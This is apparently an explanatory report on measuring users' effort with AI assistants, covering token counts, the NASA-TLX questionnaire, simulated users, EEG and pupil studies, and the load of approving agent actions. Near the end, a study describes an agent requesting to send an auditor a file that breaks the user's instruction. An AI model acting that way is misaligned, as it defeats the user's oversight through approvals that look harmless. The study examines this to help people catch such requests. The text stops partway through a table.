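If token cost reflects a burden that people feel, they should give lower ratings to sessions with higher token cost when quality is equal. Imai and colleagues tested this on six ratings, using correlations that hold quality constant. Satisfaction in the Collaborative Gym sessions fell as token cost rose, with a correlation of −0.24. Students' confidence in their own charts rose with token cost (+0.41), perhaps because people trust a result more after working hard on it. The other four ratings, which included the speed of the interaction and the quality of the outcome, had no significant relationship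 with token cost.

Imai and colleagues conclude that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring productivity. The same result could mean that tokens are a poor measure of burden, because skimming a long reply takes little effort. The study can't separate these explanations, since none of its six questions asked people how much effort they had made. A workload questionnaire would be a more direct test, though the low correlations McGregor found between clicks, time and self-rated effort suggest that its scores would only partly agree with token counts.

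### Who does the clarifying

Imai and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters of sessions by productivity score, with 59 sessions in each, to see what distinguished the productive ones. A language model labelled every message by its function, such as repairing a misunderstanding or probing (asking a question to clarify or redirect the work).

The assistant asked an average of 1.81 probing questions per session in both the most productive quarter of sessions and the least productive quarter. The most productive sessions were shorter, so the assistant probed in a larger share of its turns, 44% against 27%. The difference in timing is more informative. In the first 30% of a session, the assistant probed in 48% of its turns in the top quarter and 31% in the bottom quarter.

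Users' messages differed more clearly. Users in the bottom quarter made 0.83 repairs per session, compared with 0.22 in the top quarter, and sent about twice as many follow-up messages. Shorter sessions do not fully explain why the top quarter made fewer repairs, because repairs were also a smaller share of those users' turns (4%, compared with 8% in the bottom quarter).

The pattern fits the principle of least collaborative effort, but it is only a correlation. A clear task description from the user may make it easier for the assistant to ask a good question, and it would also make the rest of the session go more smoothly. Low effort also helped put a session in the top quarter in the first place. Across all sessions, the correlation between the assistant's rate of probing and productivity was only 0.19, and the table shows that it came from writing and travel planning. To find out whether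 early questions save effort, researchers would have to randomly assign some users to an assistant that asks them.

### What another round is worth

A score that subtracts the user's effort treats all of that effort as something to reduce. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025), later retitled *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, Shen, Chen and colleagues object that people doing open-ended work often find out what they want by taking part. They propose plotting the quality of the result against the user's effort, round by round. With a good collaborator, the result keeps improving as the user puts in more effort, and the user has reasons to continue long enough to benefit.

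One study of travel planning replaced real users with a simulator running on GPT-4o. The simulator worked with agents built on four language models for up to 30 rounds. The study used the number of rounds as a proxy for human effort and the share of checks the plan passed as a proxy for quality.

Quality rose at first with every agent and levelled off after about five rounds. An agent using Claude 4.0 Sonnet scored 0.64 on its first draft and 0.67 at the end, compared with 0.62 when it worked without the user. The GPT-4o agent scored lower with the user (0.48) than alone (0.52), because it got stuck repeating the same actions more often when they worked together.

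Shen and colleagues also calculated how quality changes if users leave when an agent stops making progress. They compared two designs of the Claude 4.0 Sonnet agent, one of which had an extra step for deciding whether to consult the user. With a patient simulated user, both designs reached the same peak quality of 0.68. In the calculation where users gave up after a run of unhelpful rounds, quality fell by 21% for the simpler design and by 35% for the one with the extra step.

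In a separate analysis of token counts, plans tended to be best when each side's share of the writing was close to usual. The best range varied by model, so it would be hard to set a general target.

The levelling-off after five rounds is weaker evidence about real people. The simulator was given the traveller's preferences at the start, and these could not change in response to a draft. Shen and colleagues' main reason for involving users is that seeing a draft can change what they want. Imai and colleagues studied real people planning trips and found a modest positive correlation between cost and quality. That is compatible with gains that shrink over time but doesn't show where they stop.

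### When a shorter exchange means less work

The shorter of the two calls about the evening train was also the easier one. Both callers wanted the same thing and got it, the utterances were simple, and neither caller had anything left to do after hanging up, so the caller in the shorter call simply had less to say and listen to.

Work with an AI assistant often fails to meet those conditions, especially the last. The teacher planning a school trip might have a short conversation because the assistant understood the request, or because the teacher gave up and finished the budget in a spreadsheet. Shen and colleagues describe a tourist who abandons an agent's confusing Rome itinerary and does the research by hand, none of which counts towards the interaction cost.

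A wrong guess or a curt reply can also keep the conversation short while leaving the teacher with more to check. One mathematics professor told Shen and colleagues that working without an agent would have been faster because verifying its flawed proofs took so long. Token counts measure the length of a proof, but even a short proof can take hours to check if it contains a subtle error.

A longer exchange can also take less effort. Answering "yes" to three simple questions may be easier than writing one complete set of instructions, even though it adds three turns. In related-work writing, sessions that took more effort tended to end in better work. If a researcher knew only that a new assistant had halved the length of these conversations, they could not tell whether it had saved people effort or left them with a less thorough survey.

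## What does the NASA-TLX questionnaire measure, and how far can it be trusted?

Researchers often ask people how hard a task felt after they finish it, because word counts do not show this. They usually use the NASA-TLX, or Task Load Index, a questionnaire designed to assess the workload of pilots and other equipment operators. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. The same task can therefore give two people different workloads if one is more skilled or sets a higher standard.

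### Six ratings and fifteen choices

Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulations, and used the results to settle on six scales. The table lists the scales with invented answers from someone who has just checked an assistant's summary of a contract while working to a deadline.

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
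|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform at that level | 70 | 4 | 280 |
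| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 285 | 15 | 960 |

The weights come from a separate step. The person sees every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. The manual from NASA then gives the overall score as the weighted sum divided by 15. Raw TLX skips the 15 choices and averages the six ratings:

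weighted score = 960 ÷ 15 = 64

Raw TLX = 285 ÷ 6 = 47.5

The weighted score is higher because this person gave the most weight to the scales they had rated highest. People don't always do that. In one of Hart and Staveland's tasks, keeping an unstable display under control, physical demand was the main source of workload even though its average rating was only 26.

On the performance scale, a low number means that the person thinks they did well, because Hart and Staveland reasoned that better performance usually goes with lower workload. NASA's instructions warn raters that this order has confused some people. If the person in the example thought they had done fairly well and mistakenly marked 70 instead of 30, their Raw TLX would rise from 47.5 to 54.2.

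The reasoning behind the performance scale is also open to doubt, since people may do well because they worked hard. When Hart and Staveland correlated each scale with a single rating of overall workload, performance had the weakest correlation, at 0.46, while mental demand and effort both reached 0.84.

### Are the weights worth collecting?

Hart and Staveland introduced weights because tasks are demanding for different reasons and people mean different things by "workload". Most researchers now leave them out. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the weighted and unweighted versions. The unweighted version, called Raw TLX, was more sensitive to changes in the task in some of the 29, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

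The weighting procedure is also rigid. Anyone who chooses consistently ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale makes up a third of the score and the bottom one is ignored, even if the person thinks all six matter about equally.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the full NASA-TLX, arguing that its weights add a personal dimension that the unweighted short version, Raw TLX, loses. They asked people to read a chart, fill in a NASA-TLX about it, and then fill in another about the first questionnaire. The seven people who began with the full version had an average weighted score of 65.29 for the chart task. Without the weights, their average was 51.81, close to the average of 50 for the ten people who began with the short version.

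The weights do contain extra information, but a higher score is not necessarily more accurate, and the study had no independent measure of workload to compare it with. The full version also took longer, with a median completion time of 156 seconds compared with 81 for the short version, and its median frustration rating was 70 instead of 40. Researchers need to collect weights only once for each type of task, so the extra time matters less in a long experiment. Showing all 15 pairs on one page might also help, but only three people tried that format.

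Whichever version researchers choose, they have to report it, because the same ratings can give scores more than ten points apart.

### How researchers use the questionnaire

Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed the use of the NASA-TLX at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, and all but two used the NASA-TLX. They examined a random sample of 75 papers in detail.

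Those papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured, including task difficulty, cognitive load and effort. Fourteen reported using Raw TLX and two reported using weights, but most did not specify. Researchers changed the scales in 14 papers, for example by using seven points instead of the original 21. Only five papers stated whether participants answered on paper or on a screen, although Hart and Staveland had found that scores averaged 7 points higher on a computer than on paper. *Design Matters* (2025) adds that the visual design of the scales and the rounding of ratings can affect results.

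Most of these problems make it hard to compare scores from different studies, but they matter less within a study that uses the same form throughout. In Hart and Staveland's test, scores from the computer and paper versions correlated at 0.94, so both ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. When people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83.

Twenty of the 75 papers compared individual scales without calculating an overall score. Babaei and colleagues object that the individual scales were never meant to measure workload on their own. Hart considers them a strength of the questionnaire because they can help a designer find the source of a problem. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who compares two assistants on six scales has six chances of finding a difference by luck, and should decide in advance which comparison counts.

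### A harder task with the same score

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire would detect a change in difficulty. Ninety-eight people typed sentences using only the space bar, while the software highlighted groups of letters in turn, each for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People needed an average of 5.64 highlighting steps per character in the easy version and 11.81 in the hard one. Yet Raw TLX averaged 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, a difference that could be due to chance.

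This failure may be less serious than it looks, because the two versions may have been closer in difficulty than the step counts suggest. Each step in the hard version took half as long, so users averaged about 5.9 seconds per character, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. The hard version may still have been more demanding, since earlier research with this keyboard found more errors at fast speeds.

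Each participant also saw only one level of difficulty. Hart and Staveland expected people to rate a task by comparing it with similar experiences, and suggested giving them a reference task. In the *n*-back study by Westbrook and colleagues, each participant rated several levels, and ratings of mental demand did rise with difficulty.

The experiment included a second questionnaire, the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, in which participants rate how heavily a task used 17 specific abilities, such as short-term memory and recognising words by ear. Its scores correlated only weakly with Raw TLX (0.23). This suggests that the two questionnaires measure different things, but doesn't show which, if either, measures workload. Raw TLX also predicted typing speed poorly, with a correlation of −0.23.

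Babaei and colleagues say that one experiment cannot invalidate the questionnaire. Their result is still a good reason not to treat equal scores as proof of equal workload, especially when different people rated each condition.

### Can the six ratings be added together?

*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) uses the theory of levels of measurement to criticise how the overall score is calculated. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, while an interval scale also has equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Adding or averaging ratings makes sense only if the steps are equal, and nobody has shown that going from 20 to 30 on frustration adds as much workload as going from 70 to 80, or as much as ten points of mental demand.

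Suppose someone rates two assistants differently on only two scales. The right-hand columns change 20 to 10, 45 to 50 and 80 to 75, which keeps the ratings in the same order.

| | Mental demand | Frustration | Average | Mental demand, renumbered | Frustration, renumbered | Average, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 42.5 |
| Assistant B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

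Assistant B has the lower workload with the first set of numbers, but Assistant A has the lower workload with the second. If the ratings show only order, we have no reason to prefer either set.

Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that the steps on the scale are unequal, because ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. A score of 80 therefore does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. They recommend statistical tests that use only the order of the scores. Such tests help compare overall scores, but researchers calculate those scores by adding the six ratings together, which already treats the steps as equal.

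Hart and Staveland acknowledged that the steps on their rating scales might not be equal, but defended the ratings on the practical grounds that scores changed when the task did. In one computer game, the average workload score rose from 47 in the easiest version to 73 in the hardest. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (De Winter, 2014) describes a view that supports this defence: constructs such as workload are tools for prediction and need not correspond to anything real. On that view, the questionnaire is useful if its scores predict something that matters, such as errors or whether people keep using a tool, and researchers have to test this for each use.

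If a person rates one assistant lower than another on all six scales, its overall score will also be lower, however the ratings are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. When a study reports all six scales, readers can see whether the overall difference depends on weighing a lower rating on one scale against a higher rating on another.

### What a score of 21 can support

Studies of AI tools often report a single NASA-TLX score as evidence that a tool is easy to use. In *Prompt-with-Me*, Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi (2025) tested a tool that helps programmers store and reuse instructions to AI models. Eleven programmers used it to add an instruction to a library, improve the wording, turn it into a template and edit the template. Their average Raw TLX score was 21.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.90 to 32.23. Li and colleagues concluded that the tool imposed only a light cognitive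 load.

That wording doesn't match Li and colleagues' own table of interpretations, which classes scores from 10 to 29 as medium. The interval also extends into the "somewhat high" category, which starts at 30. In the text, they give a different interval for the overall score, 14.55 to 44.54, but that is the interval for mental demand.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison condition in which people did the same four tasks without the tool, for example by keeping the instructions in a text file. The score shows that these 11 people found a short, guided session undemanding, but not that the tool reduced their workload. All 11 said the tool helped them write instructions faster, which is encouraging, but the study did not time them working without it.

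Scores from other studies are a poor substitute for a comparison condition, because typical scores vary with the kind of task and the setting. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and a score of 21 looks low next to that. They also cite two samples of people who only waited and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. Hart and Staveland considered comparisons between different types of task generally meaningless. Hart also wrote that researchers were a long way from finding a "redline", a score above which workload is too high for any task.

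Li and colleagues could have tested whether the tool saves effort by asking each programmer to do similar tasks with and without it, in random order, and reporting the difference. Yu and colleagues could attribute the drop in effort ratings to the chatbot because their trial assigned AI use at random.

### Low workload without good work

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if people using the assistant do less of the job. Suppose two lawyers each receive an AI-written contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause. One reads the contract and corrects the omission, while the other skims the summary and approves it.

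| | Mental | Physical | Temporal | Performance | Effort | Frustration | Raw TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who checks | 65 | 5 | 45 | 25 | 65 | 35 | 40 |
| Lawyer who skims | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both lawyers could have given these invented scores honestly. The second lawyer's workload was lower, so the lower score would be correct, but it wouldn't show that this lawyer worked better with the assistant.

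The performance scale does not correct for the missed clause, because people rate how successful they *think* they were. Someone who doesn't notice an error has no reason to give a worse rating, and may well feel more successful than someone who found one. The questionnaire also lists "complacent" with "secure" and "relaxed" in its description of low frustration. Hart and Staveland knew that people could reduce their workload by dropping tasks or lowering their standards, which is one reason they included scales for people's responses to a task as well as its demands.

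A high score is just as hard to interpret on its own. Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce a very high workload even when there is little to do, partly because it is boring. Someone who supervises an assistant that seldom makes mistakes could therefore type almost nothing and still report more workload than someone doing the task by hand.

A researcher can separate these cases by also measuring the quality of the work. For the two lawyers, the researcher could plant errors in the summaries and count how many each lawyer finds. If workload falls and people still catch as many errors, the assistant has probably saved them effort. If workload falls and they catch fewer errors, they may be checking less.

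### Forecasting the answers with simulated users

Collecting ratings from people takes time and money, and they can give them only after finishing the work. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could predict people's ratings in advance. They recruited 162 people and assigned each person one of three kinds of task: drafting an email from an attachment, buying items on a mock shopping site, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot.

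Every participant did three versions of their task, with a different scenario each time, and filled in a Raw TLX after each one. One version was a baseline, one had a more complex task and one had a worse presentation. In the worse presentation, for example, the shopping site showed item names only when the pointer was over a picture, and the chatbot restated each request, summarised what it had just shown and kept inviting the user to continue.

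Kuo and colleagues then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the ratings under four sets of instructions. The model acted either as an AI or as an imagined human, and either read the task materials or did the task. Its predictions followed the human ratings most closely when it imagined being a person and did the task. The correlation was highest for the chatbot task, at 0.834.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Kuo and colleagues calculated each correlation from 54 pairs of average ratings that covered all six scales as well as the different versions and scenarios. People rate physical demand low and mental demand high for computer work, so a model that simply rated them the same way would get part of the pattern right, even if it could not predict which version was harder.

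Overall scores are a better test of that. The table shows them on the usual scale of 0 to 100 and includes the predictions from the best set of instructions.

| Task | Rated by | Baseline | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Agent | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Shopping | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Shopping | Agent | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
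| Chatbot | Agent | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agent correctly predicted that both altered versions of every task would be harder than the baseline, but its scores for the email and chatbot tasks were far too low. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors by fitting a straight line between the agent's ratings and the human ones. They measured the improvement on the same data they used to fit the line, so the correction might work less well on a new task.

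The agent also ranked the two altered versions of the shopping site in the wrong order, giving its highest score to the more complex one when people found the badly presented one hardest. It did not mention the hidden item names in its written explanations, which may partly explain the error. The agent also reversed the order for the email task, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, although the difference between the two human averages there was small enough to be due to chance.

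These averages hide disagreement among the shoppers. Eleven of the 54 ranked the two altered sites as the agent did, so its prediction was right for them. Kuo and colleagues suggest using the method to check whether a design change is likely to add work, but advise caution in using it to choose between two changes.

The forecasts also apply to people who take the task seriously. Kuo and colleagues paid a bonus to encourage genuine effort and excluded 26 submissions that showed too little of it, such as emails drafted in under ten minutes. This made sense for a study of what the tasks demand, but it removed the users most likely to skim and approve. They mention that forecasts like these could one day provide feedback for training models. A developer who used them that way would be training the assistant to reduce a careful user's predicted workload, and the model making the predictions can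 miss what makes a page hard to use.

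## Can brain signals, pupils or a second task reveal mental effort?

People who fill in a questionnaire after a task can report only the effort they noticed and still remember. To measure effort as it happens, researchers record electrical activity in the brain, track people's eyes, or time their responses to a simple side task. These indirect measures all tend to change with mental effort, but they also change for other reasons, which researchers have to rule out before treating a reading as effort.

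There is still no standard way to measure mental effort with these methods. *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Pereira, Sigcha et al., 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people working with industrial robots. Thirteen of the studies recorded signals from the brain, ten from the heart and four from the eyes, in many different combinations. Samples ranged from 2 to 48 people, with a median of 13.

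### Brain waves

Electroencephalography, or EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power, or strength, of each. Theta waves, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, tend to get stronger over the front of the head when people hold and rearrange information in memory. Alpha waves, at roughly 8 to 12, tend to get weaker towards the back of the head when people concentrate on something they are looking at. Many researchers combine the two:

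θ/α = theta power at the front ÷ alpha power towards the back

Researchers usually take a higher theta-to-alpha ratio as a sign of more mental effort. If theta is 6 and alpha is 3, the ratio is 2. It rises to 3 if theta increases to 9, but also if theta stays the same and alpha drops to 2. Alpha drops when people open their eyes, so if someone rests with closed eyes while an assistant works, the ratio may jump when they look up, even if they aren't making more effort. Drowsiness can also raise theta, and blinking and typing add electrical noise.

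*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used this ratio to test PAWNI, a system that asks people what they need and then writes a detailed prompt for them. Four people each did one demanding task, such as planning a 16-week course on quantum computing. They used an ordinary chatbot in the first session and PAWNI in the second, wearing an EEG headset both times.

| | Chatbot | PAWNI | Change | People whose figure fell |
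|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ/α ratio | 3.39 | 2.91 | −14% | 3 of 4 |
| Raw TLX | 39.6 | 21.7 | −45% | 4 of 4 |
| Minutes on task | 44.0 | 46.5 | +6% | 1 of 4 |

The two workload measures did not match. People whose θ/α ratio fell the most tended to report the smallest drop in workload (a correlation of −0.82), although four people are too few to rule out chance. For the participant who planned the course, the ratio rose from 1.55 to 2.14 while the Raw TLX score fell from 51.7 to 27.5. Sankar and colleagues suggest that PAWNI's questions made this person think harder in a way that felt productive, and the participant said the questions raised aspects of course design they would not have considered. But a noisier recording could also have raised the ratio. The headset did not record two of the five front positions, so software estimated them from neighbouring electrodes.

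The fixed order probably favoured PAWNI, because people already knew the task when they used it and familiarity usually makes a task easier. Sankar and colleagues argue instead that this familiarity makes their comparison conservative. The ratio fell most (29%) while people waited for a reply and least (7%) while they checked one. People may have been thinking about the task as they waited, but a general difference between the two sessions, such as tiredness or drying sensors, could also explain the pattern.

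The equipment may even have affected the questionnaire answers. In the chatbot sessions, participants rated physical demand at 57.5, higher than mental demand, which is odd for desk work unless the headset was uncomfortable. Sankar and colleagues call their results exploratory, which is appropriate for a study of four people.

### Pupils and gaze

Pupils widen when people think hard, but usually by less than half a millimetre. Light can change them by several millimetres, so moving from a dark code editor to a white chat window could hide the effect of effort completely. Tiredness and emotion also change pupil size. To allow for differences between people, researchers compare each reading with a baseline:

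change in pupil size = (current diameter − baseline diameter) ÷ baseline diameter × 100%

*Working Easier or Working Harder?* (Zhang, 2026) used this measure with 27 people who played a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game played against the clock. Their partner was an AI agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Pupil size correlated at −0.275 with NASA-TLX ratings, so players with wider pupils tended to report slightly less workload. For individual players, the correlation ranged from about −0.30 to +0.48.

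Zhang reports that the overall correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance. But Zhang seems to have counted thousands of moments of play as separate observations, when 27 people playing four rounds could give at most 108 sets of ratings. The evidence for a negative relationship is therefore weaker than it looks.

Differences between players accounted for 97% of the variation in average pupil readings, leaving 3% for differences between rounds. The rounds may have been about equally demanding, but the baseline could also have exaggerated the differences between players. Zhang measured it during a single one-minute task, so if a player's pupils happened to be small during that minute, all of that player's later readings would be too high. Either way, the readings depended mostly on who was playing and gave little information about which round was harder.

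Scores in the game were highest at moderate levels of both pupil size and reported workload. Each curve explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores, and few readings fell at the extremes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people work best when effort is lowest.

An eye tracker also records where people look, which chat logs do not. It could show whether a lawyer looked at the contract before approving an assistant's summary, or how much of a long reply they read. It is harder to tell what the lawyer made of the text. A long look at one paragraph may mean that it is confusing or interesting, or that the lawyer is thinking about something else. The lawyer may also look straight at a wrong figure without noticing it.

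### A tone in the background

The secondary-task method relies on the idea that people have limited mental capacity, so a demanding job leaves less of it for anything else. Participants do their main task while responding to a simple signal, and researchers compare their response times with those from the side task alone:

slowdown = response time during the main task − response time for the side task alone

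Suppose a lawyer presses a foot pedal whenever a tone sounds. The lawyer responds in 300 milliseconds with nothing else to do, 420 while reading an assistant's summary, and 560 while comparing the summary with the contract. Reading slows the response by 120 milliseconds and comparing slows it by 260, which suggests that comparing leaves less spare capacity. A chat log would record nothing during either activity.

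This reasoning works only if the lawyer gives the main task the same priority throughout. Someone who concentrates on the tones can respond quickly but read the contract badly, so researchers also have to measure how well people do the main task. The choice of signal and response matters too, because a flashing light interferes with reading more than a tone does, and pressing a key interferes with typing. People also respond faster with practice and more slowly when they daydream, even though they are putting little effort into the work while daydreaming. The side task itself interrupts the main task and adds effort.

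Neither Sankar and colleagues nor Zhang used a secondary task, though one would suit their questions well, particularly for finding out whether people are still thinking about the job while an assistant works.

### Writing essays with ChatGPT

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known EEG study of an AI assistant, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which did not use the θ/α ratio. They studied 54 people from universities around Boston as they wrote short essays, randomly assigning 18 to use ChatGPT, 18 to use a search engine without AI answers, and 18 to use no tools. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each essay.

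Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, an estimate of how far activity at one electrode helps to predict activity at another. They compared people writing without tools to people using ChatGPT across all pairs of 32 electrodes, and counted the connections that were significantly stronger in each group. In the theta band, 65 connections were stronger in people writing without tools and 29 were stronger in people using ChatGPT. The counts were 79 and 42 in the alpha band, and 78 and 31 in delta, a band of slower waves. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT users had less to hold in mind and did less of their own thinking.

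They also asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group could do so correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The first row is striking, but participants did not know in session 1 that they would have to give a quotation. Once they expected the question, most ChatGPT users could answer it. Their poor result in session 1 may therefore reflect inattention to the wording rather than an inability to remember it.

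Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people from the no-tools group used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues found lower connectivity in the former ChatGPT users than the no-tools group had reached by its later sessions. They treat this as a possible sign of "cognitive debt", the idea that saving effort with a chatbot weakens people's thinking later. But the former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than the no-tools group had shown in session 1, when that group was also writing unaided for the first time in the study. Their lower connectivity relative to the later sessions could therefore reflect less practice at writing unaided. Everyone in session 4 also wrote about a topic they had chosen before, so familiarity with the topic may have affected both comparisons.

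The results for quotations in session 4 are contradictory. In the interview results, seven of the nine people who had switched to writing alone quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT. According to the abstract, however, the people who switched to ChatGPT had better recall. If the interview figures are right, poor recall was associated with using ChatGPT in that session and did not carry over from the earlier sessions.

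In their comment on the essay study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out this contradiction and several other problems. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data and did not explain clearly how they corrected for false positives. Their 54 participants were also few for so many tests. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues estimate that the study needed about 159, assuming a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the usual 80%.

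A lower count of connections also does not mean that a group's brain activity was weaker overall, because the counts include only connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. Stanković and colleagues add that in the beta band, which covers faster waves, ChatGPT users had more such connections than people without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues write that no theta connection was stronger with ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 they counted.

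Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings from scientists against reading too much into a small experiment. The researchers also became more cautious. Their preprint described "a likely decrease in learning skills", but on the project's website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* they call for more research into "any potential changes". The study has no well-known replication so far. It is reasonable evidence that people processed the task differently with ChatGPT, but weak evidence of lasting harm.

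### Work saved or learning lost

Even if a larger study found the same drop in connectivity, that would not show that ChatGPT had reduced the mental effort of writing. Stanković and colleagues note that lower connectivity could come from a change of strategy, shifts in attention or lower motivation. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves attributed the drop in the third session, among people using ChatGPT or a search engine, to familiarity and greater efficiency, but described former ChatGPT users' lower connectivity in the fourth session as under-engagement.

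Suppose three students use an assistant for physics homework, and all three show the same drop in brain activity. We can tell their cases apart by looking at their work and testing them later.

| What happened | Brain activity | Homework | Test a month later, without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant removed needless work | Lower | Correct | As good as before |
| The student stopped paying attention | Lower | Contains the assistant's mistakes | Probably worse |
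| The assistant did the thinking the student needed to practise | Lower | Correct | Worse |

You can't tell the first student from the third by their homework alone. In the essay study, people quoted from their essays minutes after writing them, and Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of learning anyway. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report how well the participants did.

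One result from session 4 comes closer to testing later memory. Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three topics they had written about, compared with all nine people from the no-tools group. The groups were small and included only people who were available to return, so this result is little more than a reason to run a proper test.

*PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years between students and an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts its questions to the learner. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. A researcher who saw only the study times might have concluded that AI had made learning more efficient. The worse results on the supervised questions make that much less likely,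 but the records cannot prove that AI caused the decline, because other things also changed over those ten years.

### Putting a price on mental effort

Brain activity can at best show how hard someone worked, which is different from how much they minded. Several people in the essay study's no-tools group said they had enjoyed focusing on their own thoughts. Effort discounting, the method Westbrook and colleagues used in their *n*-back study, measures the cost more directly, as the money people give up to avoid a mental task. The name refers to the value that a reward loses when people have to work for it:

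subjective value = payment accepted for the easy task ÷ payment offered for the hard task

Younger adults in that study accepted $0.98 for the easiest level instead of $2 for the four-back. This gives a subjective value of 0.49, meaning that effort reduced the reward's value by about half. For older adults, the subjective value was 0.20, a reduction of four-fifths.

Research on AI assistants has not yet adopted this method. Sankar, Kosmyna, Zhang and their colleagues did not ask people what they would pay to avoid the work. Yu and colleagues let people choose whether to use a chatbot on short tasks, but a free choice shows only which option someone prefers, not how strongly.

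A researcher could adapt the method by having people check one contract summary from each of two assistants, then choose between $10 for checking more summaries from the first and a smaller sum for checking the same number from the second. If someone finds the two offers equally attractive when the smaller one is $7, that person would give up $3 to avoid the extra effort of checking the first assistant's summaries. Unlike a brain signal or a questionnaire score, that figure is in the same units as the value of the finished work.

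However, the price would cover more than mental effort. If one assistant's summaries take ten minutes longer to check, people will also want to be paid for the extra time, so the researcher would have to make both jobs last equally long to price the mental work alone. People who skim would ask for very little, so the researcher would also have to measure how well they checked.

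## How heavy is the load of deciding, approving and checking?

Decision load is the burden of the choices, approvals and checks that an assistant leaves to a person. For example, someone who checks an assistant's contract summary has to decide whether to accept it, correct it or send it back. The load depends on how many decisions there are, how difficult they are, how much is at stake in each, and how much other work they interrupt.

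The number of approvals can be a misleading measure of the effort they take. In a day, a coding agent might ask a programmer fifty times for permission to read a file or run a test. At three seconds per answer, all fifty take two and a half minutes. The agent might also ask once for permission to reorganise a customer database. To answer properly, the programmer has to find out which programs rely on the current layout, whether there is a recent backup, and whether the change is reversible. This could take 40 minutes, 16 times as long as the fifty easy approvals together, and a wrong answer could cause permanent data loss.

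Interruptions can reverse the comparison. If each approval interrupts other work and the programmer needs a minute to get back into that work, the fifty easy approvals add another 50 minutes.

| Part of the load | What a log records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Each request and the answer | Decisions made without a request, such as whether to trust a finished draft |
| Difficulty | Seconds until the answer | Whether the person was thinking, looking something up or away from the desk |
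| Stakes | The command or file involved | What the person stands to lose |
| Interruption | When the request appeared | What the person was doing, and how long it took to return to it |

### Twelve decisions, different workloads

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of decisions constant and varied how much people could see. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data, so sending it would break the user's instruction.

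Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Median time per decision | Raw TLX | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
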